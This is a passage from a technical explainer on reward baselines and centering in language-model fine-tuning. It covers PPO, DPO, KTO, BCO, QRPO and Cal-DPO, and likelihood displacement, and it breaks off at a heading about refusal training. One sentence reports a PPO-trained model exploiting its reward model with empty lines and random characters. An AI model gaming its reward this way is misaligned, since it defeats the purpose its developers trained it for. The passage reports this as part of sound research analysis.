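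The two largest losses were in models trained on comparisons alone. Their training objective doesn't determine the offset, yet the offsets they learned still carried information about quality. This information has little value for policy gradient, because knowing that a prompt tends to get good answers doesn't help to choose between two of them. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between models fine-tuned on the raw and the centred selections, so the offset's benefit to a model trained on filtered data is also unproven.

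### Value networks and continuing tasks

PPO's baseline comes from a value network, which has to learn any constant offset in the reward. If the reward model adds 5 to every score and the value network hasn't yet learned this offset, every advantage based on the full reward is 5 too high. Wu, Zhu and colleagues proved that PPO can therefore make different updates for two equivalent reward functions, even with the same starting value network and batch. Their alternative, P3O, cancels the offset by training on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. DPO also cancels it.

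An offset that the value network hasn't learned can even change PPO's average update. With $\lambda$ below 1, a token $k$ positions before the end receives the unlearned part of the offset multiplied by $\lambda^k$. At $\lambda = 0.95$ and an unlearned offset of 5, ending the answer now gets the full 5, while continuing for another 50 tokens gets about 0.4. Until the value network catches up, a positive offset favours short answers and a negative offset favours long ones. Many systems reduce the problem by starting the value network as a copy of the reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues did, so that it begins with roughly the right offset.

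The same difficulty is far worse in continuing tasks, where an agent acts without end and gets a reward at every step. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, studied methods that discount a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ below 1. The value of a state $s$ then splits into

$$v(s) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} + \tilde v(s) + e(s)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward per step, $\tilde v(s)$ is how much better or worse the state is than average, and $e(s)$ is an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Only the last two terms help in choosing an action, but the first can dwarf them. In their three-state example the average reward is 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the states have values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, and without the constant these become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

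Reward centering in this sense means subtracting a running estimate of $\bar r$ from every reward, so that the agent never has to learn the constant. Naik and colleagues tested it with Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action, on the problem of admitting jobs to a set of servers. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the learned values were around 1,434 without centering and 0.5 with it. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all rewards substantially changed ordinary Q-learning's performance but made little difference to the centered version. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) extended the result to five deep-learning algorithms, including PPO, on simulated robots and Atari games. All five did poorly when the rewards shared an offset, and centering made them insensitive to it.

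Most of this doesn't apply to a model that writes one answer and gets one reward. Stiennon and colleagues used a discount of 1, which Lambert describes as standard for language models. With that discount, a reward offset of 5 raises every value by 5, compared with 500 in a continuing task with $\gamma = 0.99$. Centering still helps modestly because the value network doesn't have to learn the constant. Naik and colleagues say that their method doesn't apply directly to tasks that end, and that a policy-gradient baseline is only a loose analogue.

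Careless centering can make the reward useless in a task that ends. For example, if an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, subtracting the average of −1 makes every reward zero, and the agent no longer has a reason to hurry. A single reward at the end of an answer avoids this problem, because a shift adds the same amount however long the answer is. When a conversation has a reward at every turn, the shift adds up. Without discounting, an offset of 0.3 per turn adds 0.6 over two turns and 3 over ten. *MaxIM* (2026), which trains models to keep running summaries, centers its per-turn scores on zero to remove this bias toward longer dialogues.

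### Tests of centering alone

Few tests on language models isolate the effect of the reward offset, because most change something else at the same time. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), PPO soon learned to exploit the reward model with empty lines and random characters. Normalizing the rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 helped, but rescaling also changes the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward, which could explain the improvement by itself. *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models* (2025) found training on raw scores very unstable. Squashing the scores into a fixed range made learning too slow. Comparing them to a reference answer worked, but the range again changed along with the zero point.

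P3O beat PPO in 57 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4, but P3O also has no value network and clips its updates differently. By contrast, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* left its rewards unnormalized and found PPO quite robust to reward models with very different output ranges, possibly because it initialized the value network from the reward model.

Niu and colleagues switched from scores to ranks, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the zero point either, because they used GRPO, which already cancels any offset by subtracting the group mean. The case for centering rewards within each prompt therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic of noise, stale samples and fixed scores.

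## What serves as the baseline in DPO, KTO and similar losses?

Direct losses such as DPO replace the reward model with an implicit reward, computed by comparing the policy's probability for an answer with the reference model's, so there are no reward model scores to center. In DPO, each answer in a pair acts as the other's baseline. Losses that learn from single answers need a different baseline.

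### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the formula given earlier for the optimal policy under a KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$, the partition function, is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can calculate it directly. Solving for the reward gives

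$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels like any other offset that depends only on the prompt. What remains is the implicit reward, $\hat r(y) = \beta h(y)$, where $h(y)$ is the log-ratio $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. With $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

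$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-)$$

and a training step follows

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

DPO gives the two answers in each pair equal and opposite weights, so they sum to zero. Subtracting the mean reward in a group of two answers gives the same pattern. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and DPO's first step uses these weights multiplied by $\beta$.

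After the first step, a policy-gradient advantage stays at 0.5 as long as the rewards are 1 and 0, while DPO's weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.018 at 4. It never reaches zero, so when all annotators agree on a pair, DPO keeps widening that pair's margin throughout training.

### What cancellation gives up

In DPO, a pair of answers with implicit rewards of +1 and −1 has the same margin (2) and loss (0.127) as a pair with implicit rewards of −4 and −6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred answer in the first pair is about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model, while the preferred answer in the second is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ times as likely. Because the loss and gradient weights are the same in both cases, nothing in DPO stops both answers from becoming less likely, and in practice they often do.

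If both answers lose probability, others must gain it, and the loss has no term that depends on which ones.

It isn't always a mistake for a preferred answer to lose probability, though. By the formula for the optimal policy, an answer should gain probability only if its reward is above $\beta\log Z(x)$. In the earlier example, the reference model writes three outputs with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and their rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold $\beta\log Z$ is 0.83. If the dataset compares the middle output with the worst one, the middle output is preferred, but the optimal policy still lowers its probability from 60 to 45 per cent and shifts the difference to the best output. DPO's loss for this pair is the same whether the lost probability goes to the best output or to gibberish.

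### A zero point for single answers

Users usually rate one answer at a time, with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. There is then no second answer to cancel $\log Z(x)$. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took their solution from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. (In the same framework, DPO's reference point is the rejected answer.) KTO's reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model:

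$$z_0 = \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[h(y')\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(h(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-h(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are normally 1. The reference point $z_0$ is the average log-ratio over the policy's own answers, so it resembles the average-reward baseline of REINFORCE, with implicit rewards in place of real ones. In KTO, however, an answer's rating determines whether training pushes it up or down, while in REINFORCE this depends on whether its reward is above the baseline. $z_0$ affects only the strength of the push, which is $\beta\,\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))$ for $u = \beta(h(y)-z_0)$. The push is strongest, at $0.25\beta$, for an answer at the reference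 point, and falls to $0.018\beta$ when $u = \pm 4$.

Computing $z_0$ properly would mean sampling from the policy at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. They acknowledge the estimate is biased. The batch's original prompt-answer pairs would be a poor substitute, because people often picked those answers for being especially good or bad.

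Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, reached a similar loss by another route. Their method, BCO, trains the policy as a classifier that tells good answers from bad ones by their implicit rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\delta\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ -\log\sigma\big(\delta-\hat r(y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

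They proved that for a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, the sum of these two losses is always larger than the DPO loss. Multiplying out the two sigmoids shows by how much:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}}^{\text{pair}} = \log\big(1 + e^{-m} + e^{-(\hat r(y^+)-\delta)} + e^{\hat r(y^-)-\delta}\big)$$

The DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, so the last two terms are the excess. Their sum is smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between the two implicit rewards. For implicit rewards of −4 and −6, the sum is 54.6 at $\delta = 0$ and 0.74 at $\delta = -5$. Real ratings don't come in pairs, so BCO sets $\delta$ to a moving average of the midpoint between the mean implicit reward of good answers and that of bad ones.

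The next table applies these losses to the two pairs that DPO can't distinguish. The weights are in units of $\beta$, with the preferred answer's weight listed first.

| Loss | Loss at +1, −1 | Weights at +1, −1 | Loss at −4, −6 | Weights at −4, −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.127 | +0.12, −0.12 | 0.127 | +0.12, −0.12 |
| KTO, $z_0 = 0$ | 0.538 | +0.20, −0.20 | 0.984 | +0.018, −0.002 |
| BCO, $\delta = 0$ | 0.627 | +0.27, −0.27 | 4.021 | +0.98, −0.002 |
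| BCO, $\delta$ at the midpoint | 0.627 | +0.27, −0.27 | 0.627 | +0.27, −0.27 |

The joint fall raises the loss in both KTO and BCO with a fixed zero, but only BCO does much to correct it. KTO's loss is higher for the second pair, but its gradient on the preferred answer is almost zero. With the shift $\delta$ at the midpoint, BCO behaves like DPO again, and the fall no longer affects its loss. In practice BCO uses one $\delta$ for all prompts, which cancels out a fall shared by the whole dataset but not one confined to a few prompts. KTO's reference point can't fall with the answers in this way because a KL divergence is never negative.

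#### Does the reference point help?

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They also removed parts of the loss one at a time when training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a large set of rated model answers. The scores below are percentages on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and on GSM8K.

| Loss | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
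|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.1 | 40.0 |
| KTO | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| KTO without $z_0$ | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| KTO with $\log\sigma$ in place of $\sigma$ | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| KTO with a straight line in place of $\sigma$ | 6.1 | 42.0 |

Removing the reference point lowered scores by about 4 points on each benchmark, and KTO still beat DPO comfortably without it. Changing the curve lowered scores far more. The $\log\sigma$ version keeps pushing hard on good answers to which the policy assigns very low probability, and the linear version pushes equally hard on every answer throughout training. So most of KTO's advantage here seems to come from pushes that fade at both ends of the curve, and a smaller part from its choice of reference point.

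This fading can make KTO underfit. An answer labeled good that has a very low implicit reward may be mislabeled, in which case ignoring it is useful. But it may instead be a correct answer to a hard problem, which KTO then fails to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data to reduce this underfitting.

Because each answer is rated separately, KTO also has to balance good and bad answers explicitly. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ so that the good answers have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. When they discarded 90 per cent of the good answers from a Llama-7B run and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still outperformed DPO. Their recommended range gives good answers what Le Roux and colleagues call an effective proportion of 50 to 60 per cent, whereas TOPR worked best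 at 10 to 20 per cent. KTO's push on a bad answer fades much more slowly than TOPR's as the answer becomes less likely, which may be why KTO can work with less weight on bad answers. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0$ near zero, making a bad answer ten times less likely reduces KTO's push only from $0.25\beta$ to $0.247\beta$.

Jung and colleagues tested the shift $\delta$ in BCO on two models, StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B, and two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues. GPT-4 judged the answers. Without the shift, the classifier loss did worse than DPO. Adding the shift clearly improved it with both models on both datasets, enough to beat DPO with StableLM on the dialogues and with Mistral on UltraFeedback. Because only $\delta$ changed, this test isolates the effect of the zero point better than most.

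In the same comparison, KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on the dialogues. The test may have been unfair to KTO, because Jung and colleagues used the same hyperparameters throughout, while Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO's best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's.

BCO's shift becomes less reliable when one kind of rating is much more common. If a batch has one good answer with an implicit reward of +1 and nine bad ones with −1, the midpoint of the two class averages is 0, but the average over the whole batch is −0.8. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, describe this drift towards the larger class and avoid it by keeping a separate moving average for each class. They trained models to write like a particular user, with that user's texts as good examples and other people's as bad ones. When bad examples outnumbered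 good ones by 1.5 to 1 and the user had written little, their method did worse than plain supervised training unless it kept the averages separate. Separate averages mattered less when more of the user's texts were available.

### Making the partition function computable

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) handles $\log Z$ most directly, by keeping it in the loss and choosing a reward that gives it a simple formula. For the optimal policy, each answer's implicit reward should equal its reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$. If $Z(x)$ is known, a trainer can fit the policy to that target by least squares, one answer at a time.

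$Z(x)$ is hard to estimate because it is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, and rare high rewards dominate that average. With $\beta = 0.1$ and normally distributed rewards, an answer whose reward is three standard deviations above the mean contributes about $10^{13}$ times as much as one with the mean reward. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

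Their method, QRPO, replaces each reward with its quantile $q(x,y)$, the share of the reference model's answers to that prompt that score no higher. If ties are rare, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards looked like, so the partition function is the same for every prompt:

$$Z_q = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \big(q(x,y) - \beta\log Z_q - \beta h(y)\big)^2$$

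At the start of training $h(y)$ is zero, so QRPO raises an answer's probability only if its quantile is above $\beta\log Z_q$. This threshold is 0.77 for $\beta = 0.1$, 0.95 for $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.99 for $\beta = 0.001$. If the reference model wrote the training answers, only the top 23, 5 or 1 per cent of them gain probability at first. On a preference dataset where preferred answers had an average quantile of 0.91, their probability rose with $\beta = 0.1$ and fell with $\beta$ at 0.01 or below, consistent with these thresholds.

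The average quantile of the reference model's answers is 0.5, so this baseline is well above the mean and the net weight starts out negative. With plain REINFORCE on stored answers, that would lead to collapse, but QRPO gives every answer a finite target, and the gradient reverses if the policy overshoots it. But the target can be very far away. At $\beta = 0.0003$, which gave the best chat results, the top-ranked answer has a target log-ratio of about +8 and the bottom-ranked one about −3,300. Matrenok and colleagues report that models trained with such small values of $\beta$ improved fast and later deteriorated sharply, and they advise against these values for large training runs that cover many tasks.

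On fresh samples, the QRPO update is a policy gradient with a KL-penalized reward and $\beta\log Z_q$ as its baseline. This baseline equals the optimal policy's penalized reward. Cao, Yuan and Xie recommend the same baseline for stale data on theoretical grounds. Until training reaches the optimum, that baseline is higher than the current policy's average penalized reward, so early in training it removes less noise than a group mean would.

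Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method and compared the best ones. REBEL fits the difference between two answers' log-ratios to the difference between their rewards, so $\log Z$ cancels as in DPO. SimPO scores an answer by its log-probability per token. The first four columns show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4. Magpie-Air is a dataset of answers by a stronger model. The last column shows the share of test cases that Llama's programs passed on LeetCode problems. All figures are percentages.

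| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO clearly outperformed the alternatives with Llama and matched the strongest of them with Mistral. The closest comparison is REBEL, which also fits numerical rewards by least squares, and QRPO beat it by 4 to 10 points. But QRPO also replaces rewards with quantiles, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of keeping $\log Z$. On Magpie-Air, QRPO estimated each quantile from a single reference answer, so the estimate could only be 0 or 1, a crude reward even though the partition function was exact.

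Quantiles, like ranks, discard the size of differences. They also become less informative as the policy improves, because nearly all its answers eventually score above the reference model's. Updating the reference model between rounds of training makes the quantiles informative again. Right-or-wrong rewards produce too many ties for the simple formula, so they require a separate estimate of $Z$.

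### Setting the scale by hand

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, kept the preference pair and added two terms that tie each log-ratio to a fixed value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(h(y^+)-h(y^-)\big) + \Big(h(y^+)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(h(y^-)+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The squared terms have a net weight of $-2\,[h(y^+)+h(y^-)]$, which is zero at the start and turns positive if both log-ratios fall. For the pair with implicit rewards of −4 and −6 and $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratios are −40 and −60 and the targets are +5 and −5. Both log-ratios are below their targets, so training raises the probability of both answers, including the rejected one.

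Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback. On GSM8K it scored 28.1 per cent before preference training, 21.8 after DPO and 34.9 after Cal-DPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the scores in the same order were 3.2, 10.5 and 21.7. On BIG-Bench Hard, DPO and Cal-DPO scored nearly the same, at 43.3 and 43.6. They suggest that mathematics benefits most because the preferred answer there is usually the correct one, so making it less likely does more harm.

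With $\beta = 0.1$, the squared terms initially give each answer a weight of 10, compared with 0.5 from the DPO-like term. Cal-DPO is therefore mostly a regression on two fixed targets, at least early in training.

Those targets leave out $\log Z(x)$, so they can't hold for all answers at once. If half of the reference model's probability is on good answers and half on bad ones, a log-ratio of +5 would make every good answer 148 times as likely, and their probabilities would add up to 74. Subtracting $\log Z$, which is 4.3 here, from +5 and −5 gives consistent targets of +0.7 and −9.3, so good answers become twice as likely and bad ones almost disappear. The inconsistency rarely shows up when training on one pair per prompt, because two long answers have only a tiny share of the total probability. The fixed targets also reinforce the better of two bad answers. In the three-output example,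 Cal-DPO would push up the probability of the middle output, which the optimal policy lowers.

### Back to policy gradient

DPO's use of one answer as the other's baseline also works with numerical rewards. Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, subtract the KL penalty from each reward, giving $\tilde r(y) = r(x,y) - \beta h(y)$, and update on two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt:

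$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big[\tilde r(y)-\tilde r(y')\big]\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x) + \big[\tilde r(y')-\tilde r(y)\big]\nabla\log\pi(y' \mid x)$$

If the policy has just sampled both answers, this update is RLOO with a group of two, so on average it points along the true gradient of the penalized reward. On stored answers, the update is still sound without importance ratios because it reduces the squared difference $[\tilde r(y)-\tilde r(y')]^2$, the two-answer version of the variance that Cao and colleagues' update minimizes. For two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.8 and $\beta = 0.1$, the update becomes zero when the first answer's log-ratio is 2 higher than the second's.

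Giving every preferred answer a reward of +1/4 and every rejected one −1/4 turns the method into IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), a relative of DPO whose loss is $\big(h(y^+)-h(y^-)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. IPO therefore has a finite target for the margin, which DPO lacks when annotators all agree. Like DPO, both methods depend only on differences, so their losses don't change when $h(y^+)$ and $h(y^-)$ fall by the same amount.

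Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested the method on a toy bandit problem and on summarization with a learned reward. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later used it to train a model on numerical ratings from a judge model, partly because it handles any reward and needs no value network.

The partition function can also be a baseline in its own right. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* considers training a policy to match a target distribution $p(y) = P(y)/Z$, where $P$ is a non-negative score that developers choose. With $P(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the target is the optimal policy under a KL penalty and $Z$ is the same sum that cancels in DPO. Each sampled answer gets a weight of $P(y)/\pi(y)$, which acts as its reward. The average of this reward over the policy's own answers is $\sum_y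 P(y) = Z$, so subtracting the average gives

$$\frac{P(y)}{\pi(y)} - Z = Z\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}-1\right)$$

The advantage is positive exactly when the target gives an answer more probability than the policy. In the three-output example with $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that starts as a copy of the reference model has advantages of +4.5, −0.25 and −1, in units of $Z$. Without the baseline, no weight is ever negative. Even when the policy already matches the target, each sampled answer gets a weight of $Z$, so the updates are only noise, whereas with the baseline they are zero.

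An average-reward baseline changes whenever the policy does, but $Z$ stays fixed, so a trainer can estimate it from all the samples collected so far. If the answers come from another model $q$, the baseline becomes $Z\,\pi(y)/q(y)$, where the importance ratio $\pi(y)/q(y)$ keeps the baseline from changing the average update. In experiments on controlling the topic, sentiment and gender balance of generated text, adding the baseline brought models closer to their targets with fewer samples and made training with small batches more stable.

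## Why can the preferred answer lose probability, and what takes its place?

DPO gives the two answers in a pair equal and opposite weights. If every output had its own logit, this balance would ensure that a small step makes the preferred answer more likely. In real models, the preferred answer often becomes less likely even as the loss keeps falling. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. It happens despite the balanced weights because the two answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of one also changes the probability of the other.

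### How one push moves both answers

Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the gradient directions that make the preferred and the rejected answer more likely, and let $w^+$ and $w^-$ be the sizes of their weights. A small step of size $\alpha$ changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+) \approx \alpha\big(w^+\,\|s^+\|^2 - w^-\,\langle s^+, s^-\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^-) \approx \alpha\big(w^+\,\langle s^+, s^-\rangle - w^-\,\|s^-\|^2\big)$$

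The inner product $\langle s^+, s^-\rangle$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. It is large when the same parameter changes make both answers more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues derived these conditions for DPO and a family of related losses in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024).

With equal weights, the preferred answer loses probability when the inner product of the two answers' gradients exceeds the squared length of the preferred answer's gradient. Suppose both weights are 1, the preferred answer's gradient has a squared length of 1, and the inner product is 1.2. The preferred answer's log-probability then changes by $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$ per unit of step size. An inner product this large requires the rejected answer to have the longer gradient, with a squared length of at least 1.44. If that squared length is 2, the rejected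 answer's log-probability changes by $1.2 - 2 = -0.8$. The gap between the two log-probabilities widens by 0.6, so the DPO loss falls.

Yuan and colleagues report that rejected answers often have larger gradients than preferred ones. When the preferred answer has the larger gradient, both answers can gain probability, which is a problem if training is meant to suppress the rejected answer.

The threshold changes when the two answers have unequal weights. If the rejected answer's weight is three times the size of the preferred answer's, any inner product above one third lowers the preferred answer's probability. With rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline $b$ gives the preferred answer a weight of $1-b$ and the rejected answer a weight of $-b$, so the baseline sets this ratio. The table uses the same two gradients, with squared lengths of 1 and 2 and an inner product of 1.2.

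| Baseline | Weights (preferred, rejected) | Change in preferred | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.75, −0.25 | +0.45 | +0.40 |
| 0.40 | +0.60, −0.40 | +0.12 | −0.08 |
| 0.50 | +0.50, −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| 0.75 | +0.25, −0.75 | −0.65 | −1.20 |

Only baselines between 0.375 and about 0.455 move both answers in the intended direction. Such a range exists for any pair whose gradients aren't exactly parallel, but its position depends on the gradients, so one baseline won't suit a whole dataset. The ratio of the weights also matters in experiments. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on pairs of summaries, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both answers, while losses that give extra weight to the preferred answer raised its log-probability.

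### Shared words

The gradient of a long answer is a sum over its tokens, so two answers with many words in common tend to have a large inner product. Yuan and colleagues analysed two answers that differ in a single word in the middle, and found a different effect at each stage:

- Before the differing word, the contexts are identical, so equal pushes up and down cancel exactly.
- At the differing word, the preferred answer gains probability.
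- After it, the same words follow slightly different contexts, and the preferred answer loses probability.

Words that the two answers share after the differing word can lose probability because their gradients differ in length. Suppose a shared word has a probability of 0.9 in the preferred answer and 0.8 in the rejected one. The upward push on its logit is then 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. To the extent that the model treats the two contexts alike, the word becomes less likely in both. Every further shared word adds to the preferred answer's loss of probability.

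To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short messages. The preferred label gained probability only when the whole answer was one word, "Positive" or "Negative". It lost probability when both answers continued with "sentiment", and lost more when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". In a version with shared words before and after the label, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of some shared words were almost parallel.

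### Why No can turn into Yes

Yuan and colleagues also proved that a preferred answer of one token gains probability if the model initially gives several tokens equal probability and training changes only its last layer. Razin and colleagues showed that a preferred one-token answer can lose probability when training also changes the hidden state, the vector that the network computes from the text so far. Each token has an output vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. Training the model to prefer one token to another moves the hidden state along the difference between their output vectors, which may raise a third token's logit more than the preferred token's.

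Suppose the output vectors are single numbers on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden state by $-1 - (-2) = +1$, towards agreement. If No starts at 85 per cent, Yes at 10 and Never at 5, this step leaves No at 53 per cent, Yes at 46 and Never at 1. No goes from 17 to 46 times as likely as Never, so the comparison has improved as intended, even though No has lost probability to Yes.

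In a real model, the update also changes the output vectors, which directly raises the probability of No, and the vectors have many more dimensions. But the difference between two similar tokens' vectors can still be nearly at right angles to the preferred token's vector. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for No and Never had a component of length 0.16 along No's vector and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it.

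Razin and colleagues tested one-token answers on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. After a short supervised stage, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt and repeated this for ten prompts per token pair. They kept the runs in which the loss fell throughout. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over those runs.

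| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest drop, per cent | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96 to 27 | other forms of "yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85 to 1 | "No" after a space | forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99 to 77 | other forms of "yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65 to 44 | other forms of "no" | yes, Yeah |
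| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99 to 3 | other forms of "yes" | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98 to 39 | other forms of "sure" | Maybe, No, Never |

Earlier explanations for displacement were limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the supervised stage. These runs used one prompt and one-token answers, so neither long answers nor large datasets can be necessary. Displacement also occurred in models that skipped the supervised stage, though among those only Gemma moved probability to tokens with a different meaning.

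The reversals of meaning were usually brief. When OLMo was trained to prefer No to Never, the probability of Yes had risen by an average of 40 percentage points after 5 steps. After both 25 and 100 steps, the tokens that had gained the most were "no" and "No" preceded by a space. After 100 steps, the probability of No in Gemma was 84 points higher than at the start, and that of Sure in Llama was 86 points higher. The drops in the table for those two pairs were therefore temporary. They could still do lasting harm in ordinary training, which may use each pair only once or a few times.

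### Predicting which pairs cause displacement

To find harmful pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score that needs no gradients. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden states over all tokens in each answer, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

This condition has the same form as the gradient condition for equal weights, with hidden states in place of gradients. The derivation drops a set of coefficients that were mostly positive in the models checked.

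They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. Without exception, the higher a group's score, the more log-probability its preferred answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups preferred answers gained log-probability. Neither ranking pairs by edit distance (how many changes turn one text into the other) nor comparing only the answers' last hidden states predicted displacement.

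The score depends partly on length. Over 99 per cent of the inner products between Llama's hidden states for different answers were positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms. If all hidden states were the same unit vector, a preferred answer of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 400 would score $200 \times 400 - 200^2 = 40{,}000$, and swapping the lengths would give −80,000. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often the longer one. Neither rival measure was the difference in length, so the comparison doesn't show how much the hidden states contribute beyond length.

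Later papers confirm that displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works that report DPO driving both answers' probabilities towards zero. *ACPO* (2026) addresses displacement in models that handle images. *LeanPO* (2025) addresses it in models that handle video and suggests that repetitive footage makes it worse. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also traces displacement to similarity between the two answers, but adds that it depends on each answer's initial probability. In its training run, the preferred answer's probability rose slowly before it fell, so a check early in training could have missed the problem.

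### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

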